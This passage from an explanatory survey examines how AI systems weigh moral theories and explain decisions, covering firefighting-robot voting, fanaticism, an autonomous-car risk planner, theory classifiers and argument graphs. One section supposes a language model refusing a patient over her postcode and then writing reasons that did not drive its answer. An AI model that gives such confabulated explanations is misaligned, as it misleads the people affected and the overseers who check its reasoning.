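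Variance voting was much steadier, but Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which it can never settle. Two theories with equal credence disagree about the first of two steps. Whichever first step the agent adopts, it then meets situations that change the theories' spreads in favour of the alternative. The agent would alternate for as long as training continued, so how it treated anyone it met afterwards would depend on when someone stopped the training. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that a different algorithm would settle on choosing each first step half the time, but they didn't test it.

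A trained agent could still give people a partial explanation. It keeps a separate estimate for each theory, so it could display how strongly each one favoured each action. Ecoffet and Lehman note that once the spreads stop changing, training on a single combined reward is equivalent. But an agent trained that way would have no separate estimates to show. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for keeping moral trade-offs explicit for a similar reason.

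Some evidence suggests that such displays help people without training. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants who saw bars for the separate parts of an agent's reward understood the agent significantly better than those who didn't. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that a similar display helped people judge what agents preferred in a Pacman game and a highway simulation. One participant said the graph clearly showed a preference for normal pills over power pills. But points for duties and lives don't share a unit, as points for pills do. A bar for deontology would show the theory's influence on the decision, but not that the range of X in training had set the bar's length. *TREX* (2026) still describes explanation as a gap in research on agents with several objectives.

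Developers can also avoid voting. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language-model agents on one moral framework at a time "to avoid interference". Someone who objects to a decision then has only one theory to dispute. But the training rewards agents for reasoning in the framework's vocabulary, so an agent's mention of duties, for example, is weaker evidence that duties determined its decision.

### A theory with one per cent of the credence

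Ecoffet and Lehman reject lotteries between theories because an agent that draws lots at every step will eventually act on a theory with 0.1% credence, even if that theory recommends shutting down the internet forever. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, use an earlier version of FROBO to show that adding up theories' scores, rather than drawing lots, can also give a tiny minority control.

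Here the robot is in a burning block of flats. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room and will die unless FROBO goes in. Behind the closed door on the left live four people, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. Deontology favours the person it can see. Almost all the stakeholders are utilitarians, so deontology has a credence of only 0.01, but its scores are enormous:

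| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted sum | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

FROBO goes right. With these scores, utilitarianism would prevail only if the credence in deontology were below about one in 9,000. Szabo and colleagues call this *fanaticism*. They prove that expected choiceworthiness can lead to it however small the credence in a theory, because large enough gaps between the theory's scores can always offset its low credence. They assume the theories are already on one scale, so they don't think rescaling is the answer.

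They propose two alternatives. The *trimmed mean* sorts the theories by their scores for an action, drops theories from the bottom as long as their combined credence stays within a chosen limit, does the same from the top, and takes the weighted sum of the rest. With a limit of 0.1, deontology drops out for both rooms, leaving −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left. The *highest median* finds the median score for each action, weighting each theory by its credence, and picks the action with the highest median, which also sends the robot left.

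Trimming creates a sharp threshold. If deontology's credence is 0.10, it has no influence. If its credence is 0.11, it remains after trimming, the totals are about −1,101 and −112, and it determines the outcome again. Someone would have to explain to the four residents why one percentage point of support moved their neighbours' view from irrelevant to decisive. The median is never fanatical by Szabo and colleagues' definition, but any theory with more than half the credence determines the outcome regardless of the other theories. When credence is split 51% to 49%, the median has the same flaw as Nash voting in a single trolley problem. Szabo and colleagues admit that this may seem "a steep price" and suspect that a moderate amount of trimming is best, but they don't say how much.

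Both remedies discard the strongest objections of small minorities. Szabo and colleagues defend this on democratic grounds, since a society is unlikely to trust a robot that ignores what most people think. That argument is reasonable if the 0.01 is a share of the population, but weaker if it is a degree of belief, because people take precautions against disasters much less likely than one in a hundred. The family of the person on the right could at least understand the explanation that the robot left him because too few people held the view that would have protected him. Whether they should accept it depends on whether the 0.01 was in fact a share of the population or a degree of belief.

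### When both theories prefer the same room

Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences for each action and leave the method of combining scores unchanged, as they did when FROBO's forecast about the blockade was unreliable. They also lower the credence of rule-based theories in novel situations, which the rules may not have been written for. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park was not written with ambulances in mind, and a robot forbidden to let a human being come to harm might interrupt an emergency tracheostomy.

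Such adjustments can break the *weak Pareto principle* from economics, which requires a procedure to rank one action above another if every theory scores it higher. This happened in the hospital example with two-level utilitarianism. A simpler case shows why. Suppose FROBO finds two trapped patients. The one on the left is a surgeon whom many other people will need, and the fire crew has promised to come back for her. Utilitarianism scores the left room 10 and the right room 8. A duty-based theory scores them 2 and 1. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the left room ranks higher, with a weighted score of 6 against 4.5.

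Now suppose that the robot can't reliably predict how many people will need the surgeon, so it cuts the utilitarian credence for the left room to a tenth. The left room's total falls to 1.5. Rescaling the credences to sum to 1 raises it to 2.73:

| | Credence for left | Score for left | Credence for right | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.09 | 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Duty | 0.91 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
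| Weighted sum | | 2.73 | | 4.5 |

The other formula, which takes the smaller of the credence and the factor, gives 3.33. Under both formulas, FROBO goes right and leaves the surgeon, although both theories favour saving her. Under the first formula, any factor below about 0.45 would lead to the same choice.

Szabo and Modgil prove that such reversals are possible whenever a procedure meets two conditions. First, circumstances must be able to produce any pattern of credences. Second, whenever at least one theory's score for one action exceeds at least one theory's score for another, some pattern of credences must rank the first action higher. Adding weighted scores meets both conditions with either of their formulas. A reader can therefore check a published table for possible reversals. The surgeon would have been safe from a reversal if her lowest score had been above the other patient's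 highest, but her score of 2 is below his score of 8.

It is hard to find a reason that the hospital could give her. The unreliable forecast about her future patients isn't enough, because the promise also favoured her and didn't depend on any forecast. Many people would accept that the robot was being cautious, preferring a benefit it was sure of to a larger one it was unsure of, but caution doesn't explain the result either. If ten points are added to both duty-based scores, making them 12 and 11, the left room now wins by 11.82 to 9.5, even though the duty is exactly as strong as before and the forecast is just as poor.

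The result changes because the robot judges the surgeon almost entirely by the duty-based theory, whose scores happen to be low, but judges the other patient half by utilitarianism, whose scores happen to be high. If the credences were the same for both rooms, adding ten points to every score in one theory would make no difference. Ecoffet and Lehman treat such a shift as leaving a theory's preferences unchanged. Szabo and Modgil would have to deny this and hold that zero means the same thing in every theory, as Szabo and colleagues assumed in the paper on fanaticism. The hospital would then have to defend where it sets zero in each theory, as well as its weights.

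The robot could allow for a bad forecast in simpler ways. It could lower the utilitarian credence for the whole decision, in which case the surgeon wins by 2.73 to 1.64. Or it could lower the utilitarian score for saving her, since the doubt is about how much good she would do. If that score fell below 8, the other patient would score higher under utilitarianism, and the hospital could truthfully tell the surgeon's family that one theory supported the choice.

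Szabo and Modgil defend such reversals as a relative of Simpson's paradox, citing a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher overall admission rate. They say women had the higher rate in every department, but in fact women led in only four of the six largest. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the surgeon's case goes mainly to a theory that gives low scores. The comparison explains the arithmetic well but doesn't obviously justify the decision. At Berkeley, the overall figure raised a suspicion of bias against women, which the departmental figures removed. By analogy, the hospital should trust the two theories, which agree, and distrust the total.

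### Reasons in place of scores

Szabo and Modgil don't claim that their formulas describe how people adjust their moral views or how anyone ought to. They also accept much of the critics' case against weighting. They write that treating a theory as a list of scores ignores how and why it supports its judgements, and can't properly represent duty-based theories. They want systems to work with these "thicker" reasons, which people could supply in structured dialogue.

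In one imagined example, Sally is planning a holiday with an AI assistant called PAL. PAL suggests Malaga and Lanzarote. She asks for the carbon footprint of each trip and then leans towards Malaga. PAL points out that she has previously put good-value hotels first, which would favour Lanzarote. Sally answers that the weather will be lovely and she will hardly be in the hotel, so sustainability matters more this time. PAL records this for future trips.

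Sally's weights change here too, but she gives the reason for the change, and she can argue with it or take it back later. That makes the decision both intelligible and contestable for her. But Sally is the user and has time to talk, whereas FROBO has only minutes and the patients may be unconscious. The hospital would have to hold such conversations before any fire, with patients as well as staff, and record the reasons alongside the scores. Szabo and Modgil suggest something similar for the surveys that supply the credences, because people facing an unfamiliar dilemma are unlikely to feel confident in their answers and may want to hear arguments first.

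## A driving algorithm that weights three principles of risk

Like the firefighting robot, an autonomous car can't consult the people around it before it acts, so somebody has to set its priorities in advance. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) argues that these priorities mostly concern risk, because such a car seldom has to choose between lives but constantly affects who is in danger. If it drives between a truck and a cyclist, keeping away from the truck makes its passengers safer and the cyclist less safe. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp turned this idea into working software at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023).

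The weights in this software apply to principles for distributing risk, not to whole moral theories, although one of the principles comes from utilitarianism and another from John Rawls's theory of justice.

### How the planner calculates risk

At each step, the planner generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds. For every trajectory and every road user, it calculates

R = p · H

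where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm the collision would do, from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where everyone else is heading and how uncertain each prediction is.

The harm comes from a formula fitted to American crash records. It starts with how abruptly a collision would change a road user's speed:

Δv = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

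Here m₁ and v₁ are the road user's own mass and speed, m₂ and v₂ are the other party's, and α is the angle of collision. If a car of 1,600 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 80 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. A second formula turns this into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

The constants come from the crash data. They differ for people inside and outside a vehicle, and c₂ also depends on where the impact falls.

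This part of the system contains several moral choices, though it looks like engineering. *H* is the probability of an injury at or above a certain grade, so the formula doesn't distinguish a death from a serious injury that heals. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against lifelong disability, but as a result the formula counts them alike. They also leave out age and gender. In the raw data, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so they corrected for this. The car can't tell how many people are in another vehicle, so a full bus adds one risk to the total, as a lone cyclist does.

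### Three principles, a ceiling and a discount for fault

The planner gives each trajectory a cost under each of three principles. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* explains why none of them would be acceptable alone:

| Principle | Cost of a trajectory | Problem if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Least total risk (J_B) | The average of all road users' risks | May put all the risk on one person |
| Equal risk (J_E) | The average difference between two road users' risks | Prefers two certain deaths to a 1% chance of a trivial injury to one person |
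| Priority to the worst-off (J_M) | The greatest harm to anyone, raised to a power γ | Prefers certain harm of 0.99 to everyone over a 1% chance of harm of 1 to one person |

The risk cost is then

J = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − (w_B / n) · Σ rᵢRᵢ

where the *w*'s are the weights and *n* is the number of road users. The last term reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, such as a cyclist who ignores a right of way. Their share of responsibility, rᵢ, is always below 1, so their risk never stops counting altogether.

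Geisslinger and colleagues left out the division by *n* in their preprint of July 2022. In the formula as printed, the total-risk and responsibility terms together would have rewarded the planner for endangering anyone with a responsibility above 0.5 when there were two road users, or above 0.1 when there were ten. Geisslinger (2024) describes this danger in his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, and adds the division that removes it. Anyone who can do the algebra could have found the flaw in the published formula.

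The planner also has a ceiling on risk, called the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. If every available trajectory exceeds it, the planner selects one using only the risk cost, not speed or comfort. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) reports that lower ceilings can reduce risk in simulation. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the figure to public debate and compare it to a speed limit, which also trades safety against mobility.

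The three principles largely leave out duty-based ethics. When *Autonomous Driving Ethics* applies them to the trolley problem, equality and priority to the worst-off both produce ties, so any positive weight on total risk makes the car kill one person instead of five. But the example omits the difference between killing and letting die, on the grounds that a car has no preset track. That difference matters greatly in many duty-based theories, and none of the three weights represents it.

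### One choice, reversed by a weight or a passer-by

The simulations in the 2022 paper gave the three principles equal weights as an example. For his dissertation, Geisslinger ran an online survey to find better weights. In nine questions, participants chose between two ways of sharing risk between two people in danger. They judged as observers, without knowing which person they might be.

A sample question from the survey can serve as a choice between two trajectories:

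| | Person 1 | Person 2 | J_B | J_E | J_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | No risk | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Trajectory B | 70% chance of harm 0.4 | 20% chance of harm 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

The total risk is the same for both trajectories, so the weight on total risk can't affect the choice. Trajectory B shares the risk more equally, while A avoids the worst injury. The planner therefore chooses A if priority to the worst-off has more weight than equality, and B if it has less. With equal weights, the two trajectories tie at 0.44.

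The survey's average weights were about 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. With those weights, A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.49, so the car takes A, which has the lower score. Shifting weight from the worst-off to equality would reverse the choice only if equality's weight rose above 0.235, nearly double the survey's average. A smaller change in the harm model would also reverse it. If the formula put the harm to person 2 at 0.75 instead of 1, the car would take B with the survey's weights unchanged.

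If a city sets the weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, trajectory A has a score of 0.38 and B has a score of 0.34. The car takes the trajectory with the lower score, which is B. If a third person is present, a passer-by who is in no danger on either trajectory, the scores become 0.30 for A and 0.34 for B, so the car takes A instead.

This happens because the planner averages the total-risk and equality costs over everyone it detects. Adding the passer-by lowers the total-risk cost equally for both trajectories, but shrinks the difference between their equality costs from 0.40 to 0.13, while the difference in worst harm stays at 0.4. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the averaging to make the costs independent of the number of road users, but the balance between the principles still depends on that number. The passer-by has the same effect as the clinic's bank account, and it would be just as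 hard to explain to person 1 why the passer-by's presence mattered.

The planner also depends on the power γ, which the three weights don't show. In the survey question, the worst harm counts at face value (γ = 1). On the road, collision probabilities are usually tiny, which makes the first two costs tiny too. With γ at 1, the third cost would far outweigh them, so Geisslinger chose γ empirically to bring it into a similar range. If γ were 5, for example, a harm of 0.5 would count as about 0.03. γ therefore plays the same role in this planner as normalisation did in the clinic, and a weight of 0.35 from the survey may not have the same effect in traffic.

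The averages also don't describe a shared opinion. Geisslinger kept 247 of the survey's 273 participants, those who took at least two seconds over every question. For about 81% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. That suggests the three principles capture much of how the participants thought. But the weights people gave to the worst-off were spread over about 85 percentage points, so many participants would reject the average.

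### Harm in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested the survey's weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real roads and others designed to be dangerous. He compared the weights with each principle alone, with a "selfish" planner that considers only the risk to its own car, and with a baseline planner that ignores risk. The table shows the total estimated harm from all the collisions. The figures for other vehicles are his third-party totals minus the harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

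| Planner | Own car | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Harm to pedestrians and cyclists is 1.91 lower with the survey's weights than with the selfish planner, a drop of more than half. Geisslinger describes this as shifting harm from them to the autonomous car, but in his figures more of it seems to go to other motorists. Harm rises by 0.51 in the autonomous car and by 1.07 in other vehicles, whose drivers didn't choose the planner either.

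The principles' names are a poor guide to their effects. A pedestrians' association might well campaign for more priority to the worst-off, yet an algorithm using that principle alone caused more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as one that only minimised total risk. The equality principle protected them best. The survey's mixture of principles differed little from minimising total risk alone, reducing harm to vulnerable users by 0.08 and raising the total by 0.31.

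These differences are small and come from a limited number of accidents, so they shouldn't carry much weight. The scenarios are also far harder than normal traffic. The other road users follow fixed paths without reacting to the car, so Geisslinger couldn't test the responsibility term. The calculated risks also didn't always match the harm that occurred. When each principle was tested alone, the planner's own car had the lowest peak calculated risks but suffered the most actual harm, mainly because it could also hit static objects and the edge of the road.

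All these results come from simulation. In February 2023, TUM announced that it would road-test the software in its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023). Neither the simulations nor the announcement shows that any vehicle on sale uses such weights. Research on ethical trajectory planning has continued, and *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites the Munich planner.

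### What investigators could reconstruct

Geisslinger and colleagues claim in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that having only three weights guarantees that moral decisions are transparent and explainable, because a car's maker can say which principle dominated. They add that "we have no black box behavior", since investigators could examine the vehicle's calculations after an accident. They also set a demanding standard, that the people affected should have enough information to exercise their rights and challenge a decision.

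The algorithm's code is public as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* and saves logs by default. With such a log and the same software, an expert investigator could recover the trajectories that the car rejected and the risk it assigned to each person. She could then rerun the decision with a different weight or harm estimate. A driver who swerved on instinct could not provide a comparable record. But the investigator would need a complete log from the actual car, which the manufacturer would have to record and hand over.

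Published weights would also reveal differences between planners that witnesses couldn't see. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners produce such similar trajectories that the difference is hardly noticeable in a single scenario and shows up only in the totals. A cyclist could therefore ride beside a car using the selfish planner every day without knowing it.

Explaining a choice by its dominant principle is also useful, if the maker does it carefully. In the choice between A and B, total risk has the largest weight in the survey but makes no difference to the result. An honest explanation to person 1 would be that the alternative might have injured somebody else much more badly. She can understand and dispute that moral reason, so the planner can be more intelligible than the clinic was. The explanation would be incomplete in the case where a passer-by changed the result.

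The claim about black boxes is harder to accept, because the planner's probabilities come from a neural network. Suppose the network gives a child on the kerb a 1% chance of stepping into the road, and the child steps out. The log would contain the 1%, but no reason for it that the parents could assess. Telling them which ethical principle dominated would be accurate but largely irrelevant, since any reasonable weights might have led to the same crash. The published simulations vary the weights but keep the same prediction network and harm model, so they can't show which of the three matters most, though in this example the prediction clearly matters more than the weights.

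### People who never chose the car

Unlike buyers, pedestrians can't choose whether to deal with autonomous cars, and the two groups may want different weights. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* cites a study by Bonnefon and colleagues in which most participants considered cars that minimise total harm the most moral, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs. This preference gives manufacturers a reason to sell planners that favour passengers. The conflict may be milder when the choice concerns risks instead of certain deaths, because participants in a study by Krügel were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

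Geisslinger and colleagues call user choice "an important requirement", but this conflicts with their view that the settings should come from a consensus of all road users. Some philosophers have proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose a setting between altruism and egoism. The knob would give passengers more control and make the priorities clear to them, but they would also be choosing how much danger a cyclist in the next lane should bear, and the cyclist couldn't see the setting.

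A survey of observers is fairer to the cyclist than the knob is, because participants don't know whether they would be the passenger or the cyclist, but it isn't the same as her consent. About 80% of the participants were men, most were in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented. The youngest age group began at 18, so the survey included no children, who walk and cycle but can't drive.

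The responsibility term raises the question of consent most sharply, since it gives less weight to people who break the rules. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs from one who is fleeing an attacker. The car could probably not distinguish the two. A person could accept that she was at fault and still object that nobody had told her this would reduce her protection.

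Public authorities set speed limits without asking each pedestrian to consent, and people can campaign to change them. The weights and the risk ceiling could be set the same way. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* cites the European Union's ban on bull bars, which protected vehicles at greater risk to pedestrians, but notes that regulating motion planning is much more complex than banning a piece of hardware. A regulator could limit how much a car favours its own passengers, but it would also need to check the harm formula, the value of γ and the quality of the predictions. For example, a wheelchair user who approved of all three weights would still need to know how well the network predicts the movements of wheelchairs.

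## Theory percentages and argument graphs as explanations

After a crash, an investigator could work out from the Munich planner's log which principle decided the car's path. Other researchers have tried to make the moral explanation part of the output. Some of their systems give scores or percentages for how strongly each moral theory bears on a decision. Others produce a graph of the arguments for and against each option, with arrows showing which argument defeats which.

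### Three trained theories and a sum

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three copies of a language model on examples meant to reflect utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they show. They combined the three models' scores by expected choiceworthiness. They gave each theory the same credence because a survey of philosophers had found similar support for the three families of theory (32% for consequentialism, 31% for deontology and 37% for virtue ethics).

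The models only loosely represent the theories they are named after. For the utilitarian examples, crowdworkers rated the well-being of the person in a sentence, although utilitarianism counts everyone an act affects. The virtue model picks the best-fitting word from 695 character traits, and its score is how positive or negative that word is in a sentiment dictionary. If someone were told that virtue ethics had counted against her, this would mean only that the program had matched her act to a word with a negative score.

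On a test of common-sense moral judgements, the combined system was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the best single model. Takeshita and colleagues also showed 20 pairs of sentences to three doctoral students in philosophy, who found that four pairs lacked enough context to judge. The system matched the students' moral judgements on 14 of the other 16 pairs, and Delphi, an earlier model trained on people's moral judgements, matched them on 13. A difference of one pair shows very little, and the researchers did not test the system on dilemmas, where the theories are most likely to conflict.

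The sum is also less informative than it seems. Like the clinic, the system uses variance scaling over the available options. When there are only two options, any two different scores end up exactly two standard deviations apart, whether one act is slightly worse or monstrous according to the theory. With equal credences, the weighted sum is therefore a majority vote among the three models. A reader who knew that the system maximised expected choiceworthiness would assume that it had taken the stakes into account.

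Takeshita and colleagues expected the three theories' verdicts, shown next to the total, to serve as a kind of explanation, but the students disagreed. Two of the three students thought neither this system nor Delphi would help a non-expert think through a moral question, and all three thought neither would help an expert, because neither gives reasons. Takeshita and colleagues accept this and suggest adding template sentences, such as one stating that act A is more choiceworthy than act B because it has higher utility. Such a sentence would only put the score into words. They add that the system should ideally also explain why A has higher utility. A person affected would need that explanation before she could argue with the decision.

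### A point in a triangle

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, describe each case as a mixture of moral theories instead of giving it a single verdict. Each case gets three scores, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, which sum to 1. They treat these scores as a point in a triangle, which they call a normative simplex. A case at a corner belongs wholly to one theory, and a case in the centre belongs equally to all three.

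The team divided each theory into five sub-theories, such as negative utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care, and assembled 30 cases for each sub-theory, 450 in all. They took cases from online discussion forums and used the language model DeepSeek to generate more where there were too few. DeepSeek V3 also set the three scores for every case. The team treated these scores as correct because an expert check of several models found that DeepSeek's scores came closest to those of human annotators.

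A classifier then predicts the sub-theory from three numerical encodings of the text, the DeepSeek scores, and features such as the severity of the consequences, the agent's intention and the principles that the act upholds or violates. Three standard learning methods each make a prediction, and a fourth combines them. The classifier was right 88.89% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. That is a good result for such similar categories, although it partly measures how well the classifier recovers DeepSeek's version of each theory.

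The classifier identifies the moral theory that best fits a decision and the reasoning described in a text, but it doesn't make moral decisions itself. Its percentages measure how closely a description resembles other descriptions with the same label. They are not degrees of belief, like the clinic's 0.51, or shares of a population, like FROBO's 0.6.

### What "60% utilitarian" tells a patient

Aijaz and colleagues point out that people may justify withholding information as a way to prevent harm, follow an institution's rules, or protect someone vulnerable. Suppose a hospital withholds a test result from a patient and later tells her that the decision was 60% utilitarian, 25% deontological and 15% virtue-based. She doesn't learn what harm the doctors feared, how likely they thought it was, or which rule they followed.

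The same percentages could describe the opposite decision. There was a utilitarian reason to tell her, since she could have started treatment early, and a duty of candour may have required the hospital to do so. Percentages that fit both decisions can't explain why the hospital decided not to tell her. She needs the facts and judgements that led from each theory to its verdict, which the percentages leave out.

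The figure of 60% also depends on a technical setting. Aijaz and colleagues sharpened the classifier's output by setting its temperature parameter to 0.6. This would raise the largest share in a split of 60, 25 and 15 to about 75% without any change in the case. A patient who took the number as a measure of the doctors' motives would be misled.

Percentages may be more useful to an auditor, who could check whether a hospital's decisions rely heavily on one theory year after year. They can also show when a system's confidence is low. The classifier had more than 70% confidence in its first choice in only about 15% of cases, and Aijaz and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to people.

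### Whether the stated reasons did the work

A language model could write out its reasons, which the percentages don't provide, but the patient would need to know whether those reasons had produced the answer or were what *Black Box Deployed* calls "sound confabulation". She couldn't find this out from the simplex, because its input is a description of the decision. If a model refused a patient because of her postcode and then wrote a paragraph about duties to existing patients, the simplex would probably place the case near the deontological corner.

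A better check is to remove a supposed reason and see whether the answer changes. Aijaz and colleagues did something similar with their classifier, and its accuracy fell from 88.89% to 85.56% without the theory scores and the measures derived from them. All their published accuracies are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that they tested 90 cases. If so, the theory scores made a net difference in three cases, while the features describing the context made a difference in seven. The classifier names theories rather than making moral decisions, but this 2026 result shows that a system can display theory scores prominently while hardly relying on them.

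If training has rewarded a model for using a theory's vocabulary, as in *MoralReason*, reading its explanation more closely may not reveal whether the moral reasons it states drove its answer. This is a reason to doubt such explanations, but it doesn't show how often the stated reasons do drive the answer.

### Judging an act from each of its outcomes

Argument graphs avoid this problem, because the arguments are the steps of the calculation. One method comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a risky act by imagining how the decision would look after each way it might turn out. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. It works like this:

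1. List the possible outcomes of each act, with their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, assume that the act was acceptable given what the agent knew beforehand.
3. Compare that outcome with every outcome of every other act, under each moral theory. The assumption fails if the other outcome was better by the theory's standards and the other act was also the better choice in advance.
4. Choose the act with the lowest total probability of outcomes in which the assumption fails.

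Kolker and colleagues call a successful objection in step 3 an *attack*. An outcome under attack involves *negative retrospection*, which resembles regret but means that the decision was flawed when the agent made it.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If the company makes the beauty product, people can object that it knew in advance the research might have saved lives. If it does the research and the drug fails, they can object that the beauty product would have been better, but this objection fails because the research was still the better choice beforehand. The company should therefore do the research. If the drug fails, it can tell disappointed investors that it accepted a known risk for the chance of saving lives, a reason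 they can understand even if they disagree with it.

When utilitarianism is the only theory and utilities are ordinary numbers, the method always picks the act with the highest expected utility. No attack on that act can succeed, because no other act was a better choice in advance. The arguments then present the expected utility sum more clearly but don't replace it, and every number in it still matters.

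In the 2023 paper's main example, a student asks a university's automated library for help the night before a test. Other students' borrowing records show which book is useful. Recommending it would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but there is a 5% chance that the other students will find out how the library used their data. Kolker and colleagues give a pass a value of 1. If the harm of discovery is set at 1, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.49, so the library recommends it. If the harm is set at 5, the expected value drops to 0.29, just below the 0.30 for making no recommendation, so the library doesn't recommend it. The decision changes at 4.8. A student who read the arguments would learn that the harm of discovery had outweighed his chance of passing, but not that the library would have recommended the book if that harm had been set slightly lower.

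Kolker and colleagues try to avoid such exact figures by sorting utilities into classes. Anything in a higher class outweighs everything in the classes below, as if it had infinite weight. If discovery is in a higher class than passing, the library says nothing even when the chance of discovery is one in a million. They admit that this priority holds however remote the probabilities are, and that it needs careful handling.

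A designer can also forbid certain outcomes. When Kolker and colleagues add a rule against misusing personal data to the first version of the example, in which only passing counts, the rule defeats the recommendation in every outcome, while the student's interest in passing defeats silence only in the 70% of outcomes in which he fails. The library therefore makes no recommendation, even though nobody gave the rule a weight.

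### Carla's missing objection

The 2025 paper extends the method to plans with several steps and lets designers rank the theories. In its test case, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house. In the simplest version, Hal has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits two hours for a delivery and a 75% chance if he takes Carla's insulin, although she may then die.

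The program applies utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing, ranked equally. Waiting is wrong under utilitarianism in the 84% of outcomes in which Hal dies, but stealing is wrong under the ban in all outcomes, so Hal waits. Despite the equal ranking, the ban has more influence in this version, because utilitarianism could at best have tied with it, and only if waiting had meant certain death.

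Kolker and colleagues then ran a longer version in ten-minute steps, in which a theft takes time and Hal may get caught. They used one theory that counts only Hal's well-being and another that counts only Carla's:

| Ranking | Expected score for Hal | Expected score for Carla | Non-acceptability | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 | Steal |
| Hal first | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 | Steal |
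| Carla first | −10.21 | 0 | 0 | Wait |

*Non-acceptability* is the probability of outcomes with a successful objection, summed over the theories. It falls from 0.109 to 0 between the first two rows, although the expected scores for Hal and Carla stay the same. When Hal's theory ranks first, the program blocks any objection on Carla's behalf if the alternative would be worse for Hal. Her family would see a graph with no objections to the theft, even though the theft was just as dangerous for her.

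Judging by Kolker and colleagues' own figures, the 0.109 must come from Carla's theory, although they suggest that it probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. The program never blocks objections from the top-ranked theory, so an objection on Hal's behalf would still appear in the second row. The 0.109 is also close to Carla's chance of dying, which is about 0.11 if a death scores −10, as it does in the simpler version. Published numbers make this check possible, as they did in the COVID case. But if the designers can misread a result about two neighbours, Carla's family will probably find it hard to read too.

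Adding a ban on stealing, ranked equally with the other theories, raises the non-acceptability to 0.237, but this time Hal still steals. This is apparently because he usually dies before he can take anything, so only about 13% of outcomes violate the ban. A rule's influence therefore depends on both its rank and how the modeller describes the situation.

The program solved this problem in 43.6 to 59.2 milliseconds on an ordinary 2020 laptop, depending on the theories (52.1 to 77.0 in the preprint by Kolker and colleagues). But the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. If each of two plans depended on 20 yes-or-no events, each would have about a million possible outcomes, and the program might have to compare a trillion pairs for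 each theory. No one could read a graph that large, so someone would have to choose which arguments to show the people affected.

### A teenager, a smart home and the police

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes an advisor that represents each stakeholder by a set of norms and uses arguments to settle conflicts between stakeholders. In the paper's example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

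The law supplies an argument for calling the police. The parents' norms supply an argument against it, which is that the parents should deal with the matter themselves. The manufacturer's norms supply another, which is that the company should protect its customers' privacy. The teenager's argument is that smoking for a medical purpose isn't illegal. A sensor reading defeats that argument by indicating that the smoking was recreational.

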